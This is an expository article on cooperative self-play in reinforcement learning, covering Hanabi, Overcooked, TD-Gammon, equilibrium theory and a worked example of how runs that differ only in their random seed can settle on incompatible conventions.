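# Self-play for cooperative agent teams, and why random seeds lead to different policies

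## Shared-reward games, policies, self-play and random seeds

Self-play trains an artificial agent by having it practise with copies of itself. It is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever earned more. Self-play is best known for contests such as Go, chess and poker, but it also works for teams, where the copies are partners and win or lose together. The many chance events in a training run all follow from a single number, the random seed. In team games, changing only the seed may produce a second team that is as strong as the first but whose members cannot play with the first team's members at all.

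### Games with one reward for the whole team

In a shared-reward game, all players receive the same reward. No player can gain at another's expense, so any failure is one of skill or coordination. Researchers usually model such a game as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. At each step, the game has a state, which is a full description of the current situation, such as every card in every hand and in the deck. The game is "partially observable" because each player receives an observation that may reveal only part of the state. The players choose their actions, and the state, the actions and chance together determine the next state. "Markov" means that, given the current state and actions, earlier steps have no effect on what happens next. A reward function then gives the whole team a single number. A complete specification also includes the probabilities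 of the possible starting states and, usually, a discount factor γ, which is equal to or just below 1. Values below 1 make later rewards count slightly less.

A policy is the rule a player uses to pick actions. It maps the player's history, meaning everything that player has observed and done so far, to a probability for each available action. In nearly all recent work the rule is a neural network, whose weights (its adjustable numbers) determine the probabilities. A joint policy is a set of policies, one per player. In the model described by Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, "decentralised" means that the probability of any combination of actions is the product of the players' separate probabilities. The players cannot confer before a move, so they can communicate only through the moves themselves.

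The return of a game is the sum of its rewards, with the discount applied. It varies from game to game, because the start, the transitions and the choice of actions all involve chance, so training aims at its expected value. For two players, in the notation of Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, this is

J(π1, π2) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where π1 is the policy in the first seat, π2 the policy in the second, r₀, r₁ and so on are the shared rewards, and E stands for the average over everything that chance decides. Self-play looks for a pair that makes J(π1, π2) as large as possible. One can just as well fill the two slots with policies from different training runs, which gives what researchers call a cross-play score, but self-play never computes that number and does nothing to raise it. Hu and colleagues note the consequence: two agents that trained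 separately need not earn together what each earns with itself.

### Hanabi and Overcooked

Most of the evidence on how such pairings turn out comes from two games. One is Hanabi, a card game for two to five players, which *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed as a test for cooperative agents. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so each sees everyone's hand except their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team tries to build a stack from 1 up to 5 in each colour.

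On each turn a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. A hint names a colour or a rank and points out all the cards in one partner's hand that match it. Each hint uses one of eight shared tokens, and each discard recovers one. If a played card does not fit on its stack, the team loses one of its three lives. At the end the team scores a point for every card on the stacks, so the maximum is 25, though some deals make that score impossible. A team that loses all three lives scores zero.

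Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to tell the players both the colour and the rank of all 25 cards they need to play. Good teams therefore infer more from a hint than its literal meaning. If a player tells a partner that a single card is red, for example, the partner may take this as advice to play it. Such an understanding is a convention, a way to coordinate that works only if the partner follows it too.

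*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) adapts the video game Overcooked, which has no hidden cards and needs no hints. Two cooks share a small kitchen laid out on a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to the serving counter. Each delivery earns them a shared reward of 20 points. At each step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or "interact" with whatever is in front of it. A game in the original experiments lasts 400 steps, and a score of 160 means the cooks delivered eight soups.

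The difficulty depends on the floor plan, and there are five standard ones. In Cramped Room, the cooks mainly have to avoid bumping into each other. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook has a kitchen better suited to one part of the job. In Coordination Ring, the cooks travel around a narrow loop, where they can block each other. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can serve a dish alone. In Counter Circuit, the cooks do better if they pass onions across the middle counter instead of carrying them around it, but this strategy is not obvious.

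Both cooks see the whole kitchen, so each is uncertain only about what the other will do next. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) built a new version, *OvercookedV2*, that limits how far each cook can see, hides some information, and adds adjustable randomness. Researchers still use both versions. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) compares training methods on the five original layouts. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses a layout from the newer version in which one cook sees the recipe and the other has to infer it from the ingredients its partner carries.

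### The self-play loop

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, define self-play as an agent's interaction with copies or past versions of itself. In the cooperative case the copies are normally current ones, and the learning program controls every seat. A run goes like this:

1. The program creates a network with random weights.
2. Copies of the network take all the seats in a batch of simulated games. At each step every copy receives its own observation, computes its probabilities, and draws an action according to them.
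3. The simulator advances the games and pays out the shared reward, and the program records what each copy observed, what it did and what the team earned.
4. From this record the program estimates which actions led to a higher return than expected, and adjusts the weights to make those actions more probable.
5. The new weights go into all the copies, and the next batch begins.

In each training round of Forkel and colleagues' Hanabi runs, the network played 1,024 games in parallel for 128 steps, and its weights were then adjusted slightly sixteen times using the data from those games. Each run lasted ten billion steps across all games, or about 76,000 rounds. On one graphics processor, a two-player run took more than 40 hours and a five-player run more than 100. The network played only with copies of its latest version throughout.

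Algorithms differ in step 4. Policy-gradient methods estimate the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the expected return, then move the weights slightly in that direction. The usual baseline in this field is independent PPO (proximal policy optimisation). *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) tested it on team combat in a video game. Each player learns from its own observations and the team's reward, treating the other players as part of the environment. The algorithm gives no credit for moving an action's probability further than 20 per cent from its old value in one update. It also adds a bonus for choosing actions more randomly, weighted by the entropy coefficient.

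Players called "independent" can still share one network. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues used one set of weights for all players, and so did Forkel and colleagues in both Hanabi and Overcooked. The players still act differently because they see different things. In Hanabi, for example, no two players see the same set of hands. Bard and colleagues also gave the network a number identifying the player, which lets it treat the seats differently.

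The alternative is to train several networks together, either one for each seat or a larger pool. Carroll and colleagues tried both a pool and ordinary self-play. They repeatedly drew pairs of networks from the pool, trained each pair on games together, and occasionally replaced the weakest networks with copies of the strongest, with slightly altered training settings. Networks in a pool train with more partners than a network that only plays itself. But they also adapt to one another, so five networks from one pool are not equivalent to five from separate runs.

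### What a random seed controls

Computers produce random numbers by fixed arithmetic. A generator that starts from the same seed gives the same sequence every time. Different seeds give unrelated sequences, even when the seeds are close in value, so the sequences from seeds 1 and 2 are no more alike than those from seeds 1 and 5,000.

In a self-play run, the random numbers generated from the seed determine the network's initial weights, the shuffle of the deck (or the starting state, in games where that varies), which action a copy takes when the policy allows more than one, and the order in which the recorded steps enter the weight updates. These effects soon become impossible to separate. Two runs with different initial weights choose different actions, which lead to different positions, so the two networks then learn from different games even if both receive the same deals.

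A seed does not always fix a run completely. According to PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), a page in the documentation of a widely used neural-network library, identical seeds do not guarantee identical results across versions of the software, across machines, or between an ordinary processor and a graphics processor. Other libraries in the same program may have their own random number generators, which need separate seeds. Computers also round after every addition, so the order in which they add a long list of numbers affects the last digits, and parallel hardware does not always keep to one order. The library may also time several algorithms for the same operation and keep the fastest, and noise in the timing can change the choice from one run to the next on the same machine. Programmers can switch off most of these sources of variation, but doing so often makes the program slower. If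 they leave them on, a difference in the last digit may eventually change which action an agent chooses, after which two runs with the same seed can diverge much like runs with different seeds.

Changing the seed alters less than changing the program does. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) treat the number of layers, the learning-rate schedule and the method of drawing initial weights as features of an implementation, and train each implementation with eight seeds. Runs that differ only in their seed share every design decision, so any difference between their policies is due to chance.

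Testing also needs random numbers, which causes some confusion. After training, researchers freeze the weights, often have each player take its most probable action instead of sampling one, and average the score over many games with fresh deals. The seeds for those deals are separate from the training seed. Forkel and colleagues tested each Hanabi policy on 5,000 games, which took about a quarter of a second, but they trained only four or five seeds for each setting in their main comparison, which took days. Gessler and colleagues used ten training seeds and 500 games per pairing in Overcooked. Playing many test games measures one policy's score precisely, but it doesn't show what policy another training run would have produced. The sample size for that question is the number of training seeds, which was four or five in the Hanabi study and ten in the Overcooked study.

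### Two runs of one program

Bard and colleagues ran one learning program many times on Hanabi and looked at how the resulting players used hints. In one run, a colour hint meant that the partner could probably discard their fourth card. In another run with a similar final score, the choice of colour indicated which card the partner should play. Either convention works well when both players use it. But if a player from the first run is paired with one from the second, the second player responds to a hint meant as "discard" by playing a card, quite possibly the wrong one. When Bard and colleagues paired players from their ten best two-player runs, players that scored 20 or more with copies of themselves did far worse with each other, and some scored almost nothing with any partner but themselves.

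Stronger training has not removed the problem. With a low entropy coefficient, Forkel and colleagues' four-player teams averaged 24.59 points out of 25 when all four players came from the same run, but only 0.31 when each player came from a different run. A team that loses its third life scores zero, which is presumably how most of the mixed teams' games ended. The runs used the same code and settings, so the question is how a different seed alone can produce nearly perfect teams whose players fail when mixed.

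## Self-play as a training method, from TD-Gammon to cooperative teams

Self-play developed in two-player contests, where agreement between separate training runs matters far less than it does in cooperative teams. *Applications and Case Studies*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, describes Arthur Samuel's checkers program, shown on television in 1956, as an early precursor. Most researchers later gave up on the idea. Pollack and Blair recall in *Why did TD-Gammon Work?* that self-taught programs usually developed brittle strategies, good enough to draw against themselves but poor against anyone else. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro wrote at IBM in the early 1990s, revived self-play. In backgammon, one player's win is the other's loss, so TD-Gammon always played its copy as an opponent, never as a partner.

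### How TD-Gammon learned backgammon

In backgammon, two players roll dice and move 15 pieces each in opposite directions along a track of 24 points. If a piece is alone on a point, an opposing piece can land there and send it back to the start. Two or more pieces on a point keep the opponent off it. The first player to take every piece off the board wins, and wins double if the opponent has not yet taken any off.

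TD-Gammon's neural network takes a position as input and outputs an estimate of how likely each side is to win. Tesauro (1992), in *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, began with 198 input numbers that recorded only where the pieces stood and whose turn it was. Between input and output lay one layer of up to 40 hidden units. In the simplest version the output is a single number P, White's chance of winning, and training goes as follows:

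1. The program sets the network's weights to small random values.
2. It rolls the dice, lists the legal moves (typically about 20), and computes P for the position that each would produce.
3. It plays the move with the highest P if White is to move, and the lowest if Black is. The same network serves both sides.
4. It compares P for the new position with P for the previous one, and adjusts the weights so that the earlier estimate moves towards the later one.
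5. When the game ends, the actual result takes the place of the next estimate: 1 if White has won and 0 if Black has.

The adjustment in step 4 is the temporal-difference rule known as TD(λ):

w(t+1) − w(t) = α (P(t+1) − P(t)) × Σ λ^(t−k) ∇P(k), summed over k = 1, …, t

Here w is the list of weights and α is a small step size. The gradient ∇P(k) is the direction of weight change that raises the estimate for position k fastest. If P rises from 0.50 to 0.60 after a move, the rule raises the estimates for the positions that led there. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, determines how far back the correction reaches. At 0 the correction applies only to the latest estimate, and at 1 it applies equally to all earlier ones as well. Tesauro used 0.7, which multiplies the gradient for the latest position by 1, the one before it by 0.7, the one before that by 0.49, and so on. The final result is the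 only outside information about who is winning, and over many games these corrections carry it back to earlier positions.

There was little reason to expect TD-Gammon to learn well from self-play. A network with random weights plays at random, and random games can last thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 for games between competent humans. The existing convergence proofs for TD(λ) covered only linear networks making predictions, but TD-Gammon's network also chose the moves. Tesauro warned that a network adapting to its own play could get stuck in a strategy that was self-consistent but not optimal.

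The 40-unit network trained through self-play for 200,000 games, which took two weeks on a workstation (the textbook chapter gives 300,000 games). It then won 66.2 per cent of its games against Gammontool, a program typical of the commercial ones of the time. Untrained networks won about 1 per cent, and Tesauro estimated that a human expert would win about 75. An identical network trained on more than 15,000 positions labelled with an expert's preferred moves won 59.4 per cent. The self-taught network also played evenly over 10,000 games with Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier champion program, which used expert training data and hand-made inputs.

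TD-Gammon's estimates were often wrong by about 10 per cent, while the difference between a good move and a slightly worse one is often 1 per cent or less. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, explains that the network could still choose well because the candidate positions after a given roll closely resemble one another. It therefore misjudges them all by a similar amount and still ranks them in the right order.

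Tesauro next created TD-Gammon 1.0 by adding Neurogammon's hand-made inputs, which described features such as the strength of a blockade or the probability of being hit. From version 2.0, the program also looked ahead to the opponent's replies when choosing a move during play, but the training method stayed the same.

| Version | Hidden units | Training games | Human opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
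| 1.0 | 80 | 300,000 | Robertie, Magriel and Davis | lost 13 points in 51 games |
| 2.0 | 40 | 800,000 | leading players at the 1992 World Cup | lost 7 points in 38 games |
| 2.1 | 80 | 1,500,000 | Robertie | lost 1 point in 40 games |

These matches were short for a dice game, but expert analysis supported their results. Bill Robertie, a former world champion, judged version 2.1 to be within a few hundredths of a point per game of the best humans. Top players also changed their openings because of the program. For thirty years, nearly all experts had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by moving a piece to an exposed point near home. TD-Gammon preferred to split the two rearmost pieces, and within a few years this had become the standard play.

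A human could use an opening from TD-Gammon even if the opponent had never studied the program, but a hint convention in Hanabi depends on the partner knowing it.

### Pollack and Blair's challenge, and Tesauro's reply

Tesauro partly credited the dice for TD-Gammon's success. They lead the program into a wide range of positions. In a game without chance, a self-taught player may see only a narrow range and settle on a terrible strategy that happens to work against itself. Because of the dice, and because pieces move backwards only when hit, even games played with random moves eventually end and produce a result to learn from. The dice also make the true chance of winning change smoothly between similar positions, which is easier for a network to learn than the abrupt changes between winning and losing in chess.

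Jordan Pollack and Alan Blair of Brandeis University called temporal-difference learning "non-essential" to TD-Gammon's success. They credited backgammon's dynamics and co-evolution, in which the opponent improves along with the learner. To test this, they kept the self-play but replaced the learning rule with about the crudest method available.

*Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy* (Pollack and Blair, 1998) gives the fullest account of the experiment. The first champion was a network of 3,980 weights, all set to zero. Each round, the program added random noise to the champion's weights to make a challenger. The two played pairs of games with the same dice rolls but the order of play reversed, to even out the luck. If the challenger won three games out of four, the program moved the champion's weights 5 per cent of the way towards the challenger's. The threshold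 later rose to five wins out of six, and then seven out of eight. The method used no gradients and no estimates of the chance of winning. After 100,000 rounds, the champion won 40 per cent of its games against Pubeval, a moderately strong public program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences.

Pollack and Blair repeated the run ten times with the same settings, and only one run produced a competitive player. They suspected that they had raised the bar for challengers too early in the other nine. When they waited to raise it until challengers were succeeding often enough, all ten runs produced competitive players.

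Pollack and Blair also isolated the effect of the improving opponent by training players against a fixed opponent taken from round 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 of the original run. Players facing the weakest opponent learned quickly at first and then slowed, while those facing the strongest started slowly because they hardly ever won. A player that trained against its own current champion outperformed all three. Self-play kept the chance of winning near one half, where the result of a game carries the most information.

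Pollack and Blair argued that backgammon also helps because the outcome of a game stays uncertain for a long time. While the two sides' pieces can still hit each other, the leader's chance of winning typically stays below about 85 per cent, so most moves still matter. They thought this uncertainty also prevents collusion. In many games, two copies could settle into endless draws or take turns losing on purpose, and training would stall. In backgammon, an early bad move rarely decides the game, so such arrangements do not form easily. When the players share a reward, however, training promotes arrangements between copies.

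Tesauro (1998), in *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"*, objected that Pollack and Blair's hill-climbing players were much weaker than his. Pollack and Blair had thought their best player, which won 45 per cent of its games against the program Pubeval, was about equal to Tesauro's 1992 networks, which had never played Pubeval. When Tesauro tested his networks against it, the 20-unit network, almost identical in structure to theirs, won 55.7 per cent of its games, and the 40-unit network won 60.2 per cent. He estimated that the difference between winning 56 per cent and winning 40 to 45 per cent was about 400 to 550 points in the rating system human players use, roughly the gap between an average player and a world-class one.

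Tesauro also had an explanation. Pubeval scores positions with simple weighted sums, so a network that had learned how the value of one piece depends on the others should beat it. When he repeated the hill-climbing experiment, his best player reached 41 per cent, and its weights were very small. A network with such small weights behaves like a weighted sum, so its hidden units add almost nothing.

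Tesauro was right about playing strength, and his figures refute the claim that temporal-difference learning was inessential. But his result counts against one hill-climbing method, not evolution in general, since the best player in *GP-Gammon* (2005), which evolved whole programs, won 58 per cent of 1,000 games against Pubeval. His result also doesn't undermine the experiment with fixed opponents. A learner with no gradient went from knowing nothing to moderate skill, and it learned fastest when it played itself.

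### Exchanging equilibria in contests and in teams

Two backgammon programs from separate runs may have different styles, but if each has learned to play optimally, it doesn't matter which of them sits down against which. The reason is a short piece of game theory. Let J(x, y) be the first player's expected return with policies x and y. In a two-player zero-sum game the second player receives −J(x, y), so the first player wants J to be large and the second wants it small. Suppose that one run has found the equilibrium (x, y) and another run the equilibrium (x′, y′). In an equilibrium neither player gains by changing its own policy alone, so

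- J(x, y) ≥ J(x′, y), because the first player cannot gain by switching from x to x′;
- J(x′, y) ≥ J(x′, y′), because the second player cannot lower J by switching from y′ to y.

Together these give J(x, y) ≥ J(x′, y) ≥ J(x′, y′). Swapping the two runs gives J(x′, y′) ≥ J(x, y′) ≥ J(x, y). The combined inequalities begin and end with J(x, y), so all four values are equal. The pairs (x′, y) and (x, y′) are therefore equilibria too. Against y, for instance, no policy earns the first player more than J(x, y), and x′ earns that much.

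The result holds approximately for approximate equilibria. If no player in either pair could gain more than a small amount ε by switching, then J(x′, y) lies between J(x′, y′) − ε and J(x, y) + ε. An equilibrium policy also guarantees its player at least the equilibrium payoff against any opponent, including one that never trained. Self-play doesn't always reach an equilibrium, since it can cycle, as players of rock-paper-scissors do when each keeps switching to beat the other's last choice. But if a run does reach one, the payoff its policy guarantees does not depend on its training partner.

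Now let both players receive J. The simplest example is a matching game, in which two players choose Left or Right without conferring and earn 1 if they match:

| | Second player: Left | Second player: Right |
|---|---|---|
| **First player: Left** | 1 | 0 |
| **First player: Right** | 0 | 1 |

The game has an equilibrium where both players choose Left and another where both choose Right, and each gives the maximum reward. A pair that combines the first player from one equilibrium with the second player from the other earns 0.

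When two players share a reward, the proof fails at its second inequality. The second player now wants J to be large, so the equilibrium (x′, y′) gives J(x′, y) ≤ J(x′, y′). The first inequality still holds, so a pair formed by exchanging players between equilibria earns no more than the worse of the two original pairs, and there is no limit on how much less it may earn.

### Learners in the climbing and penalty games

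Caroline Claus and Craig Boutilier tried reinforcement learning on games of this kind. In the experiments that Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, report, two agents repeatedly choose one action each and receive the same reward. Each agent keeps an estimate Q(a) of what its action a is worth. After choosing a and receiving reward r, it updates the estimate:

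Q(a) ← Q(a) + α (r − Q(a))

The agent chooses actions with probabilities proportional to e^(Q(a)/T). When the temperature T is high, the choice is nearly random. As T falls, the agent increasingly picks the action that has done best. Claus and Boutilier compared "independent learners", which ignore the other agent, with "joint-action learners", which see the other agent's choices, count how often it makes each one, and estimate a value for every combination of actions.

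They began with the matching game above, with a prize of 10 instead of 1. Both kinds of agent soon learned to coordinate. In 100 trials, the independent learners reached each of the two equilibria about half the time.

The penalty game adds a safe option and a punishment. The number k is zero or negative:

| | b0 | b1 | b2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a0** | 10 | 0 | k |
| **a1** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **a2** | k | 0 | 10 |

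Three pairs of actions are equilibria: (a0, b0) and (a2, b2), worth 10 each, and (a1, b1), worth 2. Early in training the partner acts roughly at random, so a0 earns (10 + 0 + k)/3 on average and a1 earns 2/3. The safe action, a1, therefore looks better whenever k is below −8. With k at −100, both agents soon stop choosing their first and third actions and almost always end at (a1, b1). The closer k is to zero, the more often they find one of the equilibria worth 10.

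In the climbing game, agents can move from one outcome to a better one by changing a single player's action at a time, but only up to a point:

| | b0 | b1 | b2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a0** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **a1** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **a2** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

With a random partner, the first agent's three actions earn about −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7 on average, and the second agent's about −6.3, −5.7 and 1.7. Both agents therefore start with their third actions, a2 and b2, and earn 5. The second agent eventually learns that b1 earns 6 against a2 and switches. The first agent then learns that a1 earns 7 against b1 and switches too. To reach the best outcome, 11, both agents would have to switch to their first actions at the same time. If only one does, both get −30. In the run that Claus and Boutilier plotted, the agents went through these three stages in order and stayed at 7.

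Seeing the partner's actions made surprisingly little difference. A joint-action learner may have learned that (a0, b0) is worth 11, but it still picks the best reply to what its partner has been doing. Claus and Boutilier's convergence theorem states that, for both kinds of learner, the probability that the agents are playing an equilibrium approaches 1 if the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, every action keeps some probability, and exploration gradually dies out. The theorem does not guarantee a particular equilibrium, and the two games show that the agents may not reach a good one.

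They also tried optimism, in which an agent values each action as if its partner will choose the best match for it. In the penalty game with k at −10, pure optimism did badly because it makes actions a0 and a2 equally attractive and gives the agents no way to settle on the same one. When the agents weighted the optimistic value by how likely the partner was to make the matching choice, they reached a payoff of 10 every time. These preliminary experiments suggest that optimism can lead a team away from a poor equilibrium, but that agreeing on one of several equally good ones takes experience with the particular partner.

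Newer algorithms still settle on poor solutions. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested two actor-critic methods, which adjust a policy using a learned estimate of the return, on the climbing game. Both settled on the pair of actions worth 5, which is not even an equilibrium. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) attributes the general difficulty to risk, because penalties drive learners away from the best pair and they stay with actions that remain tolerable when the partner does something else. *QSIM* (2026), which proposes a new learning method, still uses the climbing game to test whether learners can escape a poor solution.

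### Deep self-play and identical policies

Deep self-play uses a large network instead of a short table of action values, and agents play a whole game of Hanabi or Overcooked instead of making a single choice. An action's estimated value still comes from play with the current partner. The biggest change is that the players share one network, so each update changes all of them at once, while Claus and Boutilier's agents could each change only their own half of a joint action. With two players, the training objective is J(π, π), the return of a policy π paired with a copy of itself.

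What kind of solution can this reach? Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, prove a general result. Its conditions are these:

- The game has finitely many players and actions, and all players receive the same payoff.
- Some players are interchangeable, meaning that if they swap strategies, the expected payoff stays the same. These players all use the same strategy, which may be any probability distribution over the actions.
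- That shared strategy is a local optimum: no small change in its probabilities, made by all the interchangeable players alike, raises the expected payoff. If there are several groups of interchangeable players, the same must hold for small changes in all the groups' strategies together.

By the theorem, the players are then in a Nash equilibrium, so no player can raise the payoff by changing only its own policy, however large the change. "Global" in the title means that a player may consider changes of any size, not that the team has found the best solution.

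The proof is by contradiction. Suppose n interchangeable players are at a local optimum with expected payoff U, but one of them could raise it to U + g, with g above zero, by switching to some action a. Now suppose that every player instead switches to a with a small probability p and otherwise plays as before. The probability that exactly one of them switches is np(1 − p)^(n−1), or roughly np, and the average gain in that case is g. The probability that two or more switch is at most of the order of p². Payoffs in those cases may be very low, but they are finite, so for small enough p the expected gain of about npg exceeds the expected loss. The team can therefore improve through a small change that all its members make alike, which contradicts the assumption of a local optimum.

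The theorem covers long games if one treats a complete plan, with an action for every history a player might see, as a single action. It can also apply when the players' situations differ. In Overcooked's Asymmetric Advantages layout, the two kitchens are different, but if the program assigns the cooks to them at random, the choice of a plan for both kitchens is symmetric. Emmons and colleagues call this the veil of ignorance, after the philosopher John Rawls, because the players choose their plans before they know their roles.

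Real training meets the third condition only approximately. The proof needs a strategy that can shift a little probability onto any single action, and a network's weights may not allow that without changing its behaviour elsewhere. A run can therefore stop at a point that is locally optimal for the weights and not for the strategy. In a large game nobody can easily check which has happened. Near misses do limited harm: if the strategies are within a distance δ of a true local optimum, no player can gain more than 4δ times the largest payoff. (The distance measures how much probability would have to move to turn one set of strategies into the other.)

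Even an exact local optimum may be a poor one. In the penalty game, suppose both players choose the safe middle action. If both shift a small probability p to the first action, they lose about 4p through mismatches and gain only about 10p² from both choosing the first action. The pair is therefore at a local optimum with a payoff of 2, although 10 is possible, and by the theorem neither player can improve on it alone.

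Giving agents identical strategies can also rule out the best solution. Emmons and colleagues describe two self-driving taxis and two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. The payoff is 2 if the taxis serve different groups and 1 if they both go to the same one. Two taxis with the same strategy do best by each tossing a coin, for an average of 1.5. This is an equilibrium because neither taxi can raise the average by changing its own strategy while the other keeps tossing a coin.

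This random strategy is an unstable equilibrium once the taxis may differ. If one starts going to work 51 per cent of the time, the other does strictly better by always driving home, and then the first does best by always going to work, so together they earn 2. But if both drift towards work at once and each then responds by driving home, they earn 1. A second theorem, which excludes certain games with ties, shows that a local optimum among identical strategies is still a local optimum when players may differ if and only if it involves no randomness. Emmons and colleagues searched for the best identical strategies in randomly generated games with two to five players and two to five actions. The best strategy they found was random, and hence unstable, in 36 to 60 per cent of games, depending on the size of the game. In games built to reward everyone for choosing the same action, it was always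 stable.

The theorem doesn't guarantee a unique solution either. In the same experiments, a single search starting from random probabilities found the best known solution up to 93 per cent of the time in small games, but as little as 24 per cent in harder ones. The other searches in each game used the same algorithm but found worse solutions.

When several solutions are equally good, the self-play score does not show whether agents from different runs can work together. In the penalty game, one run may settle on the first action and another on the third, depending on little more than the seed. Both outcomes are stable equilibria among identical players and earn the maximum of 10. A player from the first run paired with one from the second earns k, which is −100 in Claus and Boutilier's harshest version of the game.

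## Why training runs that differ only in the seed reach different solutions

In the matching game, the seed can determine which of two equally good solutions a training run reaches, and the game is small enough to work through a whole run by hand. Two copies of one policy each choose action A or B, and they earn 1 if their choices match and 0 if they don't.

### A training run worked by hand

Let p be the probability that the policy chooses A. Both copies choose A with probability p² and both choose B with probability (1 − p)², so the expected reward is

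J = p² + (1 − p)²

The program does not adjust p directly. It adjusts a weight θ, which can be any number, and the logistic function p = σ(θ) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) turns the weight into a probability. A weight of 0 gives p = 0.5, and positive weights favour A. J changes with p at the rate 2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2, and p changes with θ at the rate p(1 − p). Multiplying the two gives the gradient:

dJ/dθ = p(1 − p)(4p − 2)

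Each update adds the gradient, times a step size, to θ. The gradient is positive when p is above 0.5, which raises p further, and negative when p is below 0.5, which lowers it further. At exactly 0.5 the gradient is zero and the policy does not change, but this point is unstable because any small deviation grows. J is also at its minimum there, with a value of 0.5.

Suppose one seed starts the policy at p = 0.55 and another at p = 0.45. With a step size of 5, which is large but keeps the table short, the first run begins at θ = 0.201. Its gradient is 0.55 × 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.0495, so the first update raises θ by about 0.25 to 0.448, and p rises to 0.610. The second run moves by the same amount in the opposite direction, so its p falls to 0.390.

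| Updates | p in run 1 | p in run 2 | Reward of either run with its own copy | Reward of run 1 with run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.550 | 0.450 | 0.505 | 0.495 |
| 1 | 0.610 | 0.390 | 0.524 | 0.476 |
| 2 | 0.726 | 0.274 | 0.602 | 0.398 |
| 3 | 0.867 | 0.133 | 0.769 | 0.231 |
| 4 | 0.938 | 0.062 | 0.884 | 0.116 |
| 5 | 0.962 | 0.038 | 0.927 | 0.073 |

With more updates, p approaches 1 in the first run and 0 in the second. Each finished policy earns 1 when paired with a copy of itself, but the two policies earn 0 when paired with each other. The last two columns add up to 1 in every row, so as training raises the self-play score, it lowers the mixed pair's score by the same amount.

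If half of all seeds lead to A and half to B, pairs of policies from different seeds still earn an average reward of 0.5, the same as two untrained policies. But after training, half of those pairs always succeed and the other half always fail. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two robots that meet head-on and must each swerve left or right. If self-play picks the side at random, robots from separate runs crash half the time.

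### Basins of attraction

A solution's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which training reaches it. With exact gradients, every starting point above 0.5 is in the basin of "always A", and every starting point below 0.5 is in the basin of "always B".

Real training estimates the gradient from a batch of sampled games, which adds noise. The seed determines this noise as well as the starting value of p. At p = 0.5, the simplest estimate is the number of games in which both copies chose A, minus the number in which both chose B, divided by the size of the batch. This estimate averages zero, but in a batch of 100 games it is typically about 0.07 above or below zero. With a step size of 5, that moves p from 0.5 to about 0.41 or 0.59. A run that starts exactly on the boundary therefore soon leaves it, and a run that starts just to one side can end up on the other.

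Basins can differ in size. Suppose matching on B gives a reward of only 0.5. Then J = p² + 0.5(1 − p)², its slope in p is 3p − 1, and the boundary moves to p = 1/3. A run that starts at p = 0.3 settles on B and gets 0.5, although A would give twice the reward. If the seeds spread the starting values of p evenly between 0 and 1, a third of the runs would settle on B, but almost none would if all the starting values were close to 0.5. How often runs reach a solution therefore depends on both the size of its basin and where runs tend to start.

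A safe option does not necessarily keep runs together. Forkel and colleagues use this game, again with one reward for both players:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Action 1** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **Action 2** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Action 3** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Any two players who choose action 3 earn 1, whichever runs they come from. Let s be the total probability that the shared policy gives to actions 1 and 2, and d the difference between those two probabilities. The expected reward is J = 1 + 2d² − s². If the policy always plays action 3, J is 1. If it shifts a small probability ε to action 1, both s and d equal ε and J rises to 1 + ε². Self-play can therefore improve on action 3, the safe action, by moving towards action 1 or equally well towards action 2. In the penalty game, by contrast, a small shift away from the safe action lowers the reward. Policies that reach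 the optimum in the present game earn 2 with their own copies and −2 with a policy that settled on the other action. In a large pool split evenly between the two, random pairs average 0, which is less than the 1 they would have earned by playing action 3.

### How the copies reinforce an early accident

In the matching game, an action's value depends entirely on how often the other copy chooses the same action. If one copy chooses A with probability p, the other earns p on average by choosing A and 1 − p by choosing B, so A is worth 2p − 1 more than B. An update that raises p therefore also raises the value of A in the next batch of games.

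A single agent gets no such feedback. If two actions both give a reward of 1, its expected reward is the same for every p, and the exact gradient is zero everywhere. Sampling noise can still shift its preference, but the reward does not amplify the shift. If one action gives a higher reward, the gradient raises its probability from every starting point.

Near the balance point, the feedback makes any deviation grow exponentially. The gradient there is about θ/4, so with step size η each update multiplies θ by roughly 1 + η/4, or 2.25 in the example above. A run that starts at 0.501, a deviation fifty times smaller than before, passes 0.55 after five updates.

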